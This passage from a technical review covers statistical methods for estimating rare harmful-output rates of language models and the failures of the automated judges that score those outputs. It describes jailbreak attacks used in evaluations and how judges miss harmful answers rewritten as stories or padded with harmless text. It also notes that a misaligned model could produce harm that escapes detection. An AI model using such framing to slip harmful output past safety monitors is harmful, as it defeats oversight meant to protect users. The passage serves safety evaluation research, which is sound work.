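If a small change of wording can matter so much, the rate for one prompt is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. Angell and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is that at least one of n new prompts has a judged rate above some level τ. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a rate of τ or less. If the new prompts are independent draws from the same population, the answer is

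1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of prompts exceed τ, for example, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and compared the forecasts with the other 70%. The forecasts matched well at several levels of τ.

The new prompts were hardly unseen, however, because the random split put rewordings of the same original prompt in both parts. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given prompt fell in the larger part is about 1 in 7,500. Holding back whole groups of rewordings would have been a stronger test. The outcomes in the larger part were also estimates based on the same judge, so a forecast could accurately predict how often the judge flags answers and still be wrong about how often they are harmful.

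This method cannot forecast rates above the highest one in the evaluation set. Jones, Tong and colleagues had already extrapolated to such rates in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They convert each prompt's rate P into a score, −log(−log P). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in that score when the score is high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

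In tests with up to 1,000 evaluation prompts and up to 90,000 new ones, the forecast of the highest rate was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Jones and colleagues assumed that the new prompts came from the same source as the evaluation prompts, which would not be true if attackers adapted.

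Measuring a rate for every prompt by repeated sampling took a lot of computation, so most of their tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. This needs no judge, but it misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched each for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and the researchers suggested using importance sampling to reduce the computation. Angell and colleagues present their method as a way to do this.

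Combining the two would make the forecast more sensitive to judge errors. A mistake that affects only a few prompts has little effect on an average over all of them, but it can have a large effect on a forecast based on the ten highest scores. Suppose that 1,000 prompts have true rates around one in a million, and that answers to five of them use a style that the judge wrongly flags once in a hundred. Those five prompts would have the highest scores and largely determine the forecast. Reading the flagged answers for the ten highest-scoring prompts would take little effort and could catch such errors.

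### Better judges and access to weights

Besides the judge's ordinary mistakes, Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection. They also argue that better judges will make their method more useful. A more careful judge costs more per answer, so judging fewer answers matters more. Drawing 1,000 answers for each of the 313 prompts requires 313,000 verdicts per target model, compared with 3.13 million for the brute-force runs, so a judge ten times as expensive per verdict could be used for the same total cost.

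This argument is sound if the better judge has fewer false alarms on heavily weighted answers. If the judge makes independent random errors, the saving can disappear, as in the running example. There is no sign of this in the comparison with brute force, but the comparison included only prompts with at least one flagged answer in 10,000 draws.

The judge's errors would matter more on ordinary prompts. Angell and colleagues chose prompts that elicit bad answers often enough for brute force to measure, but they hope eventually to estimate rates for a realistic population of harmless requests. If the true rate there were one in a million, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.00002 would report a rate about 21 times too high. That false-positive rate is the highest the Olmo result allows if the rate is uniform. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the same judge's reported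 rate would be only about 10% too high.

Steering also requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside evaluator cannot steer a model that is available only through a company's interface. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a separate proposal by drawing every token from the target model.

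## Weighted ensemble sampling: what happens when the definition of harm changes

Evaluators often change what they count as harmful by replacing a judge, rewording its instructions or moving its cut-off. Rejudging existing answers takes less compute than generating new ones, but importance sampling makes this risky because the old judge's flags usually shaped the proposal and so determined which answers it produced. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing every token from the target model. The judge's scores only help determine which unfinished answers get more continuations.

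### Copying and merging unfinished answers

Weighted ensemble sampling comes from biophysics, where Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. For a language model it works as follows:

1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into bins, ideally so that those in the same bin have similar chances of ending in a flag.
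4. Give every occupied bin the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the bin's answers at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that the judge flags.

Suppose 1,000 answers start with a weight of 0.001 each. After a few tokens, 990 have begun to refuse and 10 have begun to help. With one bin for refusals and one for helpful answers, each gets 500 places. The ten helpful openings have a total weight of 0.01, so each becomes about 50 copies with a weight of 0.00002 per copy. The 990 refusals are reduced to 500, with a weight of 0.00198 each. Every copy then continues independently. If the judge flags five of the finished helpful answers and no refusals, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.0001. Brute-force sampling would have continued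 each of the ten openings only once and probably found nothing.

These weights measure how much of the target model's output each answer represents. Unlike w(x), they are not ratios of probabilities, and computing them doesn't require p(x). An outside evaluator could therefore use the method through any interface that can continue a partial answer.

### Why the bins cannot bias the estimate

Let v(s) be the probability that the target model, continuing from the unfinished answer s, produces an answer that the judge flags. Let uᵢ be the weight of unfinished answer sᵢ. The sum Σ uᵢv(sᵢ) starts at the judged rate θ_J because every answer is empty at the start. Extending the answers changes the individual values v(sᵢ) but not the expected sum, since the tokens come from the target model.

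Copying and merging don't change the expected sum either. In a bin with total weight W and n places, each place goes to answer i with probability uᵢ/W and carries the weight W/n. The bin's expected contribution is therefore

n · (W/n) · Σ (uᵢ/W) v(sᵢ) = Σ uᵢ v(sᵢ)

which is what it was before. The rule for forming bins has dropped out, so it can use anything known at that stage, including the judge's scores for unfinished answers. Random error in those scores costs precision but causes no bias. The verdicts on the finished answers matter more, because they determine what the method estimates. It converges to the same θ_J as importance sampling and brute force, with all the judge's systematic errors.

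Random false alarms also cause the same problem as in the running example. One false alarm on a refusal with a weight of 0.00198 adds about twenty times as much to the estimate as the five harmful answers combined. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the variance is roughly twice that of brute force. Extra bins for helpful answers would leave fewer places for refusals, so each false alarm would add more to the estimate.

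### Gains and losses against brute force

Liu and colleagues derive the variance for a large ensemble whose bins are fixed in advance. In each round, every bin adds a term equal to the square of its probability under the target model, divided by its share of the places, and multiplied by how much the chances of a flag will vary among its answers after the next stretch of text. A bin therefore adds more variance if it mixes openings that are likely to lead to a flag with openings that are not, especially if the bin is probable and has few places. Doubling the number of bins halves each bin's share, so it reduces the variance only if the variation within bins, weighted by squared probability, falls by more than half.

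Liu and colleagues first bin the answers by the target model's activations, because the judge's score is not very informative after a few tokens, when no harm has appeared yet. The activations can indicate where an answer is heading. A clustering algorithm sorts answers with similar activations into 12 bins, and the method switches to the judge's scores later.

Their first test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often a classifier would rate the model's 20-token continuation of a story about a girl and a cabinet as toxic. Brute-force sampling gave a rate of 12.4 per million. For comparison, they ran Angell and colleagues' steered proposals and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a function to guide each token towards a toxic continuation. Every run used 14,336 draws, and these two methods used 10,240 of them to build the proposal.

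The gain in this table is the number of brute-force draws equivalent to one draw. Liu and colleagues report it only for the ensembles. The other two gains come from applying their formula to the reported spreads.

| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Spread between runs, per million | Gain over brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, random bins | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble, judge's score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 |
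| Ensemble, latest token's activations, then score | 11.9 | 29.3 | 1.01 |
| Ensemble, averaged activations, then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.47 |
| Steered proposal | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.62 |

A gain below 1 means brute force would have been more precise with the same number of draws. With random bins, 91% of runs returned zero. Even the best ensemble had a relative error of about 160% in a single run, and reducing that to 20% would take about 930,000 draws, compared with two million for brute force. The paper also ranks the methods by how close their means came to the brute-force rate, but that rate comes from 13 flagged answers in about a million draws, so it has a relative error of 28%.

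The effective sample size was misleading again. For the best ensemble, it was 752 among flagged answers alone, which would suggest a relative error below 4%. But the formula assumes that the flagged answers are independent, and many of them descend from the same few openings.

The second test used StrongREJECT prompts. The main results for Llama-3.1-8B cover three prompts, with five runs per method and 1,024 draws per run. The ensemble here is the version that starts with activations. The errors compare each method's mean with the estimate from 10,000 brute-force draws, and the gains again come from applying the formula to the reported spreads.

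| Prompt category | Brute-force rate | Error, ensemble | Error, steered proposal | Error, twisted method | Ensemble's gain over brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 13.9% | 30.9% | 54.4% | about 0.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 15.8% | 43.8% | 79.3% | about 0.6 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 25.6% | 128.8% | 100% | about 5 |

Five runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but the pattern makes sense, since brute force already works well for an event that happens 3% of the time. The comparison also puts steered proposals at a disadvantage, because three quarters of their draws went to tuning for a single prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned one proposal and used it for 313 prompts.

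However, these figures count answers, not judge calls. The ensemble method re-sorts partial answers into bins every 16 tokens over 256 tokens, so even if activations replace the judge in the early rounds, it needs about ten judge scores per answer. With an expensive judge, these extra calls could cancel the saving.

### Rejudging old samples

In the StrongREJECT tests, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.5, 0.7 or 0.85, depending on the prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues had used 0.75 for every prompt. With a weighted ensemble, the evaluator can switch to a new cut-off or a new judge without generating new answers, by applying it to the finished answers and adding up the weights again. The result is unbiased because the proof holds for any bins, including bins designed for a different judge.

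A proposal tuned to the old judge's flags is less adaptable. Suppose the judge in the running example misses a tenth of harmful answers because it passes any harmful instructions written in verse. Tuning makes flagged prose common but might leave harmful verse as rare as it is under the target model, at one answer in 100,000. If a corrected judge then rejudges 10,000 old samples, there is about a 90% chance that they contain no harmful verse, and the estimate is 0.00009 instead of the correct 0.0001. If they contain one such answer, with a weight of about 1, it adds 0.0001 and more than doubles the estimate.

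The usual loss is small here because the judge misses only a tenth of the harm, but it can be larger. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a check of 200 answers in which the judge missed 24% of the failures that a human identified.

Removing false alarms is much easier. If the corrected judge flags only some of the answers that the old judge flagged, the proposal already produces those answers often, and rejudging the existing draws removes the rest from the estimate. In the running example, this would remove about eleven twelfths of the estimate without any new draws.

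Liu and colleagues tested the harder change, in which more answers count as harmful. They ran each method on another TinyStories prompt with a toxicity cut-off of 5, then applied lower cut-offs to the same samples. The table gives the error of the mean over 40 runs, and the ensemble column covers four ways of forming the bins.

| Cut-off | Brute-force rate | Twisted method | Steered proposal | Weighted ensembles |
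|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 0.0000439 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% to 14.4% |
| 4.5 | 0.0000658 | 16.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% to 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.000122 | 37.3% | 36.1% | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.000289 | 60.9% | 58.1% | 1.2% to 14.1% |

At the lowest cut-off, both proposal methods estimated less than half the correct rate. They found less than a third of the probability that the change in definition had added. The brute-force run contained about 300 flagged answers at that cut-off, so it is accurate enough to show a gap of this size.

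However, changing the cut-off is a mild version of changing the judge. All the cut-offs apply to the same score, so the newly flagged answers are near misses, which the ensemble's bins already separated from ordinary stories. A different judge might flag answers that the old one scored as completely harmless. Bins based on the old scores would put these among the ordinary answers, where merging removes most copies. The gain of 0.18 for random bins suggests that when bins are unrelated to the event, the estimate is unbiased but worse than brute force. Bins based on activations offer some protection because they don't depend on the judge, and they might put verse in its own bin.

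### Coverage and variance

Liu and colleagues say that proposals may lose coverage when the definition of harm changes. They prove that this happens for the ideal proposal, which is the target model's distribution restricted to answers the old judge flags. That proposal can never produce an answer that only the new judge flags, so no reweighting can recover the new rate. But nobody can build the ideal proposal, and a practical one can avoid the problem by drawing a tenth of its answers from the target model. It can then produce any answer the target model can, no weight exceeds 10, and its estimate is unbiased for any new judge.

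What remains is a problem of variance. Let ρ be the share of the new judged rate that comes from newly flagged answers, and η the probability that the old proposal produces one of them. Liu and colleagues show that with N samples, the squared relative error is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

If newly flagged answers make up half the new rate and the old proposal produces such an answer once in 100,000 draws, the relative error with 1,000 samples is at least 500%. About 99 runs in 100 would contain no newly flagged answers and would typically report half the correct rate.

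Drawing a tenth of the answers from the target model limits the variance to about that of brute force with a tenth as many draws. This is a useful safeguard if the judge changes, but for the newly flagged answers it may provide no more than a small brute-force sample.

### Tilted chains, nested events and extrapolation

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply the target model's probability for each text by exp(−λφ), where φ is a score computed from the text and λ sets how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. The exponential is never zero, so the tilted distribution still covers every text the model can produce. They sample from it with a Metropolis–Hastings chain, which cuts the current text at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. A single chain cannot give the rare-event probability,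 so they run chains at several values of λ and estimate all the normalising constants together.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on readability and log-probability, which a program can compute exactly. With a judge, errors in the final labels would carry over to the estimate as usual. If the judge also supplied φ, its score would affect both the acceptance step and the weights. The sampler would then have to keep each noisy score with its text, as in the pseudo-marginal method. Dorman and colleagues note that φ can be an easily computed stand-in for the quantity of interest, so a simple program could guide the chains and the judge would only have to label the samples.

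*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts subset simulation to estimate how often a population of users, a few of them attackers, gets a model to violate its safety policy. It derives the score that defines the nested events from labelled examples and the activations of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, whereas engineers normally have to design that score. Each level keeps roughly the top tenth of the samples. For populations with at least one attacker per thousand users, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The theoretical guarantee limits how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, but it doesn't limit underestimation, the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

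Judge error affects SCARCE because a judge labels the violations. Wang and colleagues use the nested events to estimate the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, then multiply it by precision divided by recall, both of which depend on those labels. Precision is the share of cases above the threshold that are violations, and recall is the share of violations above the threshold. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. In the running example, the judge's precision is about one in twelve on the target model's answers but 99.9% on the proposal's. Using the second figure to correct the judged rate would give an estimate about twelve times too high.

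Extrapolation from blends with a less safe model avoids measuring rare events. It assumes that the logarithm of the judged rate follows a straight line from one blend to the next. False alarms matter much less because harm is common at the blends it measures. Suppose the true rate falls tenfold with each step towards the target model, from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001 and finally 0.0001. The running example's judge would report 0.0909 and 0.00999 at the first two blends, and extending the line through these points to the target model gives 0.00012. This is much closer to the true rate than 0.00109, the judged rate to which importance sampling converges.

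But the result depends entirely on the straight line, and a judge whose sensitivity changes from blend to blend would alter its slope. The line is hard to check by brute force, because false alarms would push the measured rates above it even if the true rates followed it exactly. The line can also miss kinds of harmful answers that the target model occasionally gives but the less safe version rarely does.

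## A human audit of 6,642 flagged answers

Every sampling method described so far estimates how often a judge flags the target model's answers. People have to read the flagged answers to find out how many are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a human audit of StrongREJECT, the judge that Angell and colleagues used. People labelled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged and found 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful answers and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless ones. It also notes that the number of answers falls as the human harm rating rises, so most of the answers were clearly harmless.

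Precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) depends on where the answers come from. The 22% therefore can't be applied to a weighted sample, and a precision measured on a weighted sample can also be badly misleading.

### The answers and the labels

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and gave them to Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. They used direct prompting, which leaves the request unchanged, and four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). Best-of-N can collect up to 10,000 answers to a single request. StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

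The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used the labelling service Labelbox for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the service's assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

The labels run from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counts as harmful. An answer at level 3 gives some relevant information but surrounds it with caveats or leaves it incomplete. Labellers rated whether the answer was an attempt to comply, not whether its information was correct, so malicious code that could not run could still count as harmful. By a stricter standard, such as whether the answer would help an attacker, the harmful share would probably be below 22%.

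StrongREJECT could be a good judge despite its low precision, because even a good judge has low precision when harmful answers are rare. Many attack attempts end in refusals, and the running example's judge would have a precision of only about 21% if three answers in 10,000 were harmful. The audit can't show StrongREJECT's false-positive rate or how much harm it missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed.

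### Four other judges

The researchers then tested four other judges on the flagged answers: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

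| What changed | Judge and measure | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, with direct prompting | HarmBench classifier, accuracy | 45% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 58% (Gemma 27B) |
| Prompting method, on Llama-3.1-8B | JailJudge, ranking score | 0.48 (GCG-REINFORCE) | 0.64 (GCG) |
| Requests included | All four judges, average accuracy | 57% or 53% (all 100) | 70% (the 41 easiest to judge) |

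The ranking score is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the judge ranks answers no better than guessing, and moving the cut-off cannot improve the score. Accuracy also varied across HarmBench's topics, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation.

The researchers released the 41 easiest requests as a benchmark called ReliableBench. They chose these requests by the judges' accuracy on the same answers, so the 70% figure may be too high for new answers. The benchmark also leaves out the requests where harm is hardest to recognise, which may include some of the most important.

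The paper's title compares judges to a coin flip, which is too harsh as a description of judges in general, because StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in this test. Suppose another judge flags 1% of all harmless answers but half of those that StrongREJECT wrongly flags. It would do little better than chance on the harmless answers in this test, even though it is right about 99% of harmless answers overall.

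The test measures how well a second judge could filter out StrongREJECT's false positives, and the result is poor. If the second judge is 57% accurate on harmful and harmless answers alike, keeping only the answers that both judges flag raises precision from 22% to 27% but discards 43% of the harmful answers StrongREJECT flagged.

### Agreement among judges

Evaluators often treat agreement among several judges as a sign that they are right. The researchers tested this with a score based on h, the share of judges that flag an answer:

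agreement = 1 + h log₂ h + (1 − h) log₂(1 − h)

With four judges, the score is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split evenly. The average score over the answers to each request did not reliably predict accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

In another test, the researchers selected the answers that three of the judges had all got wrong and gave them to the fourth. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. On answers that exactly one of the other three had got right, the judges' accuracy ranged from 34% to 45%. If the judges made mistakes independently, the others' errors would not have affected the fourth judge's accuracy. Adding more judges of this kind would therefore confirm many false alarms instead of removing them.

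### The effect on reported success rates

Studies of attacks usually report the share of requests for which at least one answer was flagged. The researchers corrected these success rates by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

The correction is rough, because it applies a precision measured per answer to a success rate measured per request. Suppose that each flagged answer has an independent 22% chance of being harmful. A request with N flagged answers then has at least one harmful answer with probability

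1 − (1 − 0.22)^N

The chance that at least one flag is correct is 22% for one flagged answer, 71% for five and 92% for ten, so multiplying by 0.22 overcorrects when there are many flags. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. That helps if the judge's errors are independent, but if the judge misreads a model's stock reply to a request, all ten flags may come from the same mistake.

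Judges' estimates of how common harm is can also differ by more than a factor of ten. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to label the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% unsafe, while a Granite judge labeled 4.4% unsafe. HarmBench therefore labeled at least 93% of Granite's flagged answers safe, and each of those is either a false alarm by Granite or a harmful answer that HarmBench missed.

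### Errors that depend on the answer

The audit compared answers to different requests, so its differences in accuracy could come from style, subject or how borderline the answers were. *Know Thy Judge* isolates style. It starts with 100 answers, half of them harmful, and uses a language model to rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. Fresh human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so rewriting hardly changed which answers were harmful. The story versions had the largest effect on the judges:

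| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | Flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

There were only 50 harmful answers, so the rise of 0.24 in HarmBench's miss rate represents 12 answers, and smaller differences in the table could be chance. Still, the first three judges all became more lenient towards stories, while Llama Guard became slightly stricter. Deliberate changes can raise the miss rate much more. When the researchers added a long harmless passage to the end of each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful one.

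The kind of answer matters as well. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three small models from recent families whether each answer complied with the request, and compared the verdicts with human labels:

| Error | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a generic refusal | 3% | 0% | 38% |
| Missed an incomplete but compliant answer | 79% | 67% | 27% |
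| Missed a substantive compliant answer | 74% | 82% | 30% |

Gemma has the lowest miss rates, but it would be useless for estimating rare harm. If a target model gave such refusals 99.99% of the time, Gemma's judged harm rate would be about 38%. Qwen's would be about 3%, still hundreds of times too high.

Davis and colleagues propose a judge that infers from an answer alone what request the answer would satisfy, then compares that request with the real one and several decoys. Its mean error was at most 1.2% on refusals but about 43% on substantive compliant answers. For the attack that varied most, the spread in reported success rates between the three models fell from 82 percentage points to 12. Each model also guided its own run of the attack, so this spread includes differences in the answers as well as the verdicts.

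Judges' accuracy also varies with the subject and the target model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT-4.1-mini judge's agreement with people was especially low on answers from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models.

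### Newer judges

More recent judges do much better than those in the coin-flip audit, although they were tested on different answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, used GPT-5.4-mini to score compliance, relevance and harmful content separately, and flagged an answer only if all three scores were high enough. On 600 human-labelled answers, the combined verdict was right 89.0% of the time. It flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. The false-alarm rate was highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%, and the miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biological threats.

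*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. Its accuracy was 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general-purpose model came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The version in the audit was fine-tuned, so the two results don't contradict each other.

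Older judges can also score well on a favourable sample. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), WildGuard agreed with a human on 525 of 540 answers, or 97.2%, but two thirds of the prompts were requests a model should answer.

A judge can have high agreement with a reference judge and still miss every harmful answer. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time but found no compliant answers, whereas the reference judge found 128.

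The smallest judges often labelled compliant answers as evasions when they were written as fiction or history. Across Bin Safi's two main sets, the reference judge found 41 compliant answers to requests framed as fiction. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b, a larger model that reasons before it answers, labelled 37 as compliant. The reference judge probably undercounted compliant answers too. On the labelled samples, human reviewers found compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference judge found 16.5% and 14.9%, although the samples were small and the reviewers used a more detailed set of categories.

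Agreement is almost useless as a measure of a judge's quality when the event is rare. In the running example, a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99% of the target model's answers, while the judge that catches 90% of the harmful answers is correct on only 99.9%.

### Precision under the proposal and the target model

Precision has the same problem, because it depends on how common harm is among the judged answers. For any source of answers, the odds that a flagged answer is harmful are

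(r/f) × (harmful share)/(harmless share)

where r and f are the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on answers from that source. In the running example, r/f is 900. The odds are therefore 900 to 1 under the proposal, where half the answers are harmful, and only 0.09 to 1 under the target model, which is why the precision falls from 99.9% to 8.3%.

Mu's figures for JADES allow the same calculation for a real judge. On the set where its accuracy was 95.2%, 73 of the 330 answers were harmful. The published scores imply that JADES correctly flagged 67 of these and wrongly flagged 10 others, for a precision of 87%. The table shows how both judges' precision would change if harm became rarer and their error rates stayed the same.

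| Harmful share of the answers | Precision, running example's judge | Precision, JADES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 90% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 0.24% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use because the 330 answers included no explicit refusals. Refusals make up most of a well-behaved model's responses to harmful requests and should be easier to judge. But to reach a precision of even 50% at the lowest harmful share, JADES would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, and a test on a few hundred answers could not establish a rate that low.

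### Spot checks of a weighted sample

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 answers from the proposal in the running example, and a colleague reads 100 of the 4,505 flagged ones, chosen at random. Only about five of the 4,505 are false alarms, but their large weights make them 92% of the estimate. There is an 89% chance that all 100 answers the colleague reads are harmful, in which case the colleague would reasonably conclude that the judge is excellent. The colleague would have to read about 2,000 flagged answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one false alarm.

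The spot check correctly measures precision among the proposal's answers, but the evaluator needs to know it for the target model:

Σ p(x)m(x)Y(x) / Σ p(x)m(x) = rθ/θ_J

This can be estimated from the same sample by counting each flagged answer according to its weight:

Σ w(xᵢ)JᵢY(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)Jᵢ

In the running example, the harmful answers add 0.9 to both the numerator and the denominator, and the false alarms add 10 to the denominator, so the ratio is 0.9/10.9, or 8.3%. The colleague can discover the problem without reading all 4,505 answers, because if they pick flagged answers with probability proportional to weight, each pick has a 92% chance of being a false alarm.

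An unweighted check can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose that half of the proposal's answers are harmful, a quarter are garbled text, and a quarter are refusals. If the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers, half of the garbled ones, and none of the refusals, its precision on the proposal's answers is 78%. But if the target model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and garbled text only once in ten million, the judge's precision under the target model is above 99.9%, and its false alarms would hardly affect the estimate.

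The 22% precision from the coin-flip audit could be misleading in the same way. Attacks can produce distorted text that models rarely write in response to ordinary prompts, and Angell and colleagues used no jailbreaks. The precision of their flags could be higher than 22%, because the judge had less distorted text to misjudge, or lower, because harmful answers were rarer.

Heavily weighted answers may also need more than one reader, because people make mistakes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, and their agreement score was only 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the running example, wrongly confirming one false alarm with a weight of 2 would add 0.0002, twice the true rate, to the estimate.

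Reading flagged answers can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed. That requires reading some of the answers it passed, as Timm and colleagues did. Their sample shows that weights matter here too. For the two models that gave most of the harmful answers, they chose about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Their published rates appear to be unweighted shares of the 600 labelled answers, and imply that about 58 of roughly 200 unflagged answers from these two models were harmful. If the judge flagged only a tenth of these models' answers, and the sample was otherwise representative, the miss rate would be about 73% instead of 23.6%.

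## Correcting with the judge's error rates: from an antibody survey to language models

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can estimate the true rate of harm from the judged rate. Epidemiologists have done this since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and several recent papers apply their formula to language-model judges. The correction works well when the event is common. But when harm is much rarer than false alarms, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimate, and measuring that rate precisely enough can take more human labels than measuring harm directly.

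### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In terms of the judge's error rates, the judged rate is

θ_J = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (θ_J − f)/(r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). When the judge's error rates are constant, the corrected estimate is the average of the corrected verdict C over the target model's answers.

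A small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot, because the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, 0.00109 − 0.001 in the running example. If the evaluator believes f is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate is 0.00021, about twice the true rate. If they believe it is 0.0011, the corrected rate is slightly negative. An error in the sensitivity r matters much less. Taking r to be 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the estimate only to 0.00011.

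### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive. The first version of their preprint, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had already been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people. The county had confirmed about 1,000 infections at the time.

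The researchers had two sets of validation data for the test. Among 401 blood samples known to be free of the antibodies, 2 tested positive, so the estimate of f was 0.5%. Among 122 samples known to contain them, 103 tested positive, so the estimate of r was 84%. Applied to the raw positive rate, the correction gives

(0.0150 − 0.0050)/(0.844 − 0.005) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. The published figures were higher mainly because the researchers also weighted the participants to match the county's population, which raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.8%. A false positive from an under-represented group then counted for more than one from a well-represented group, much like a heavily weighted false alarm in importance sampling.

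Two false positives in 401 is weak evidence about f. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the test would produce about 60 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people, more than the 50 positives observed. Even if f were 1.5%, enough to explain every positive, a validation set of 401 would contain two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time.

Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the survey in *Bayesian Analysis of Tests with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (2020). They estimated r, f and the prevalence together, so that uncertainty about r and f carried over to the prevalence. With the original validation data, the plausible range for the prevalence extended down to zero.

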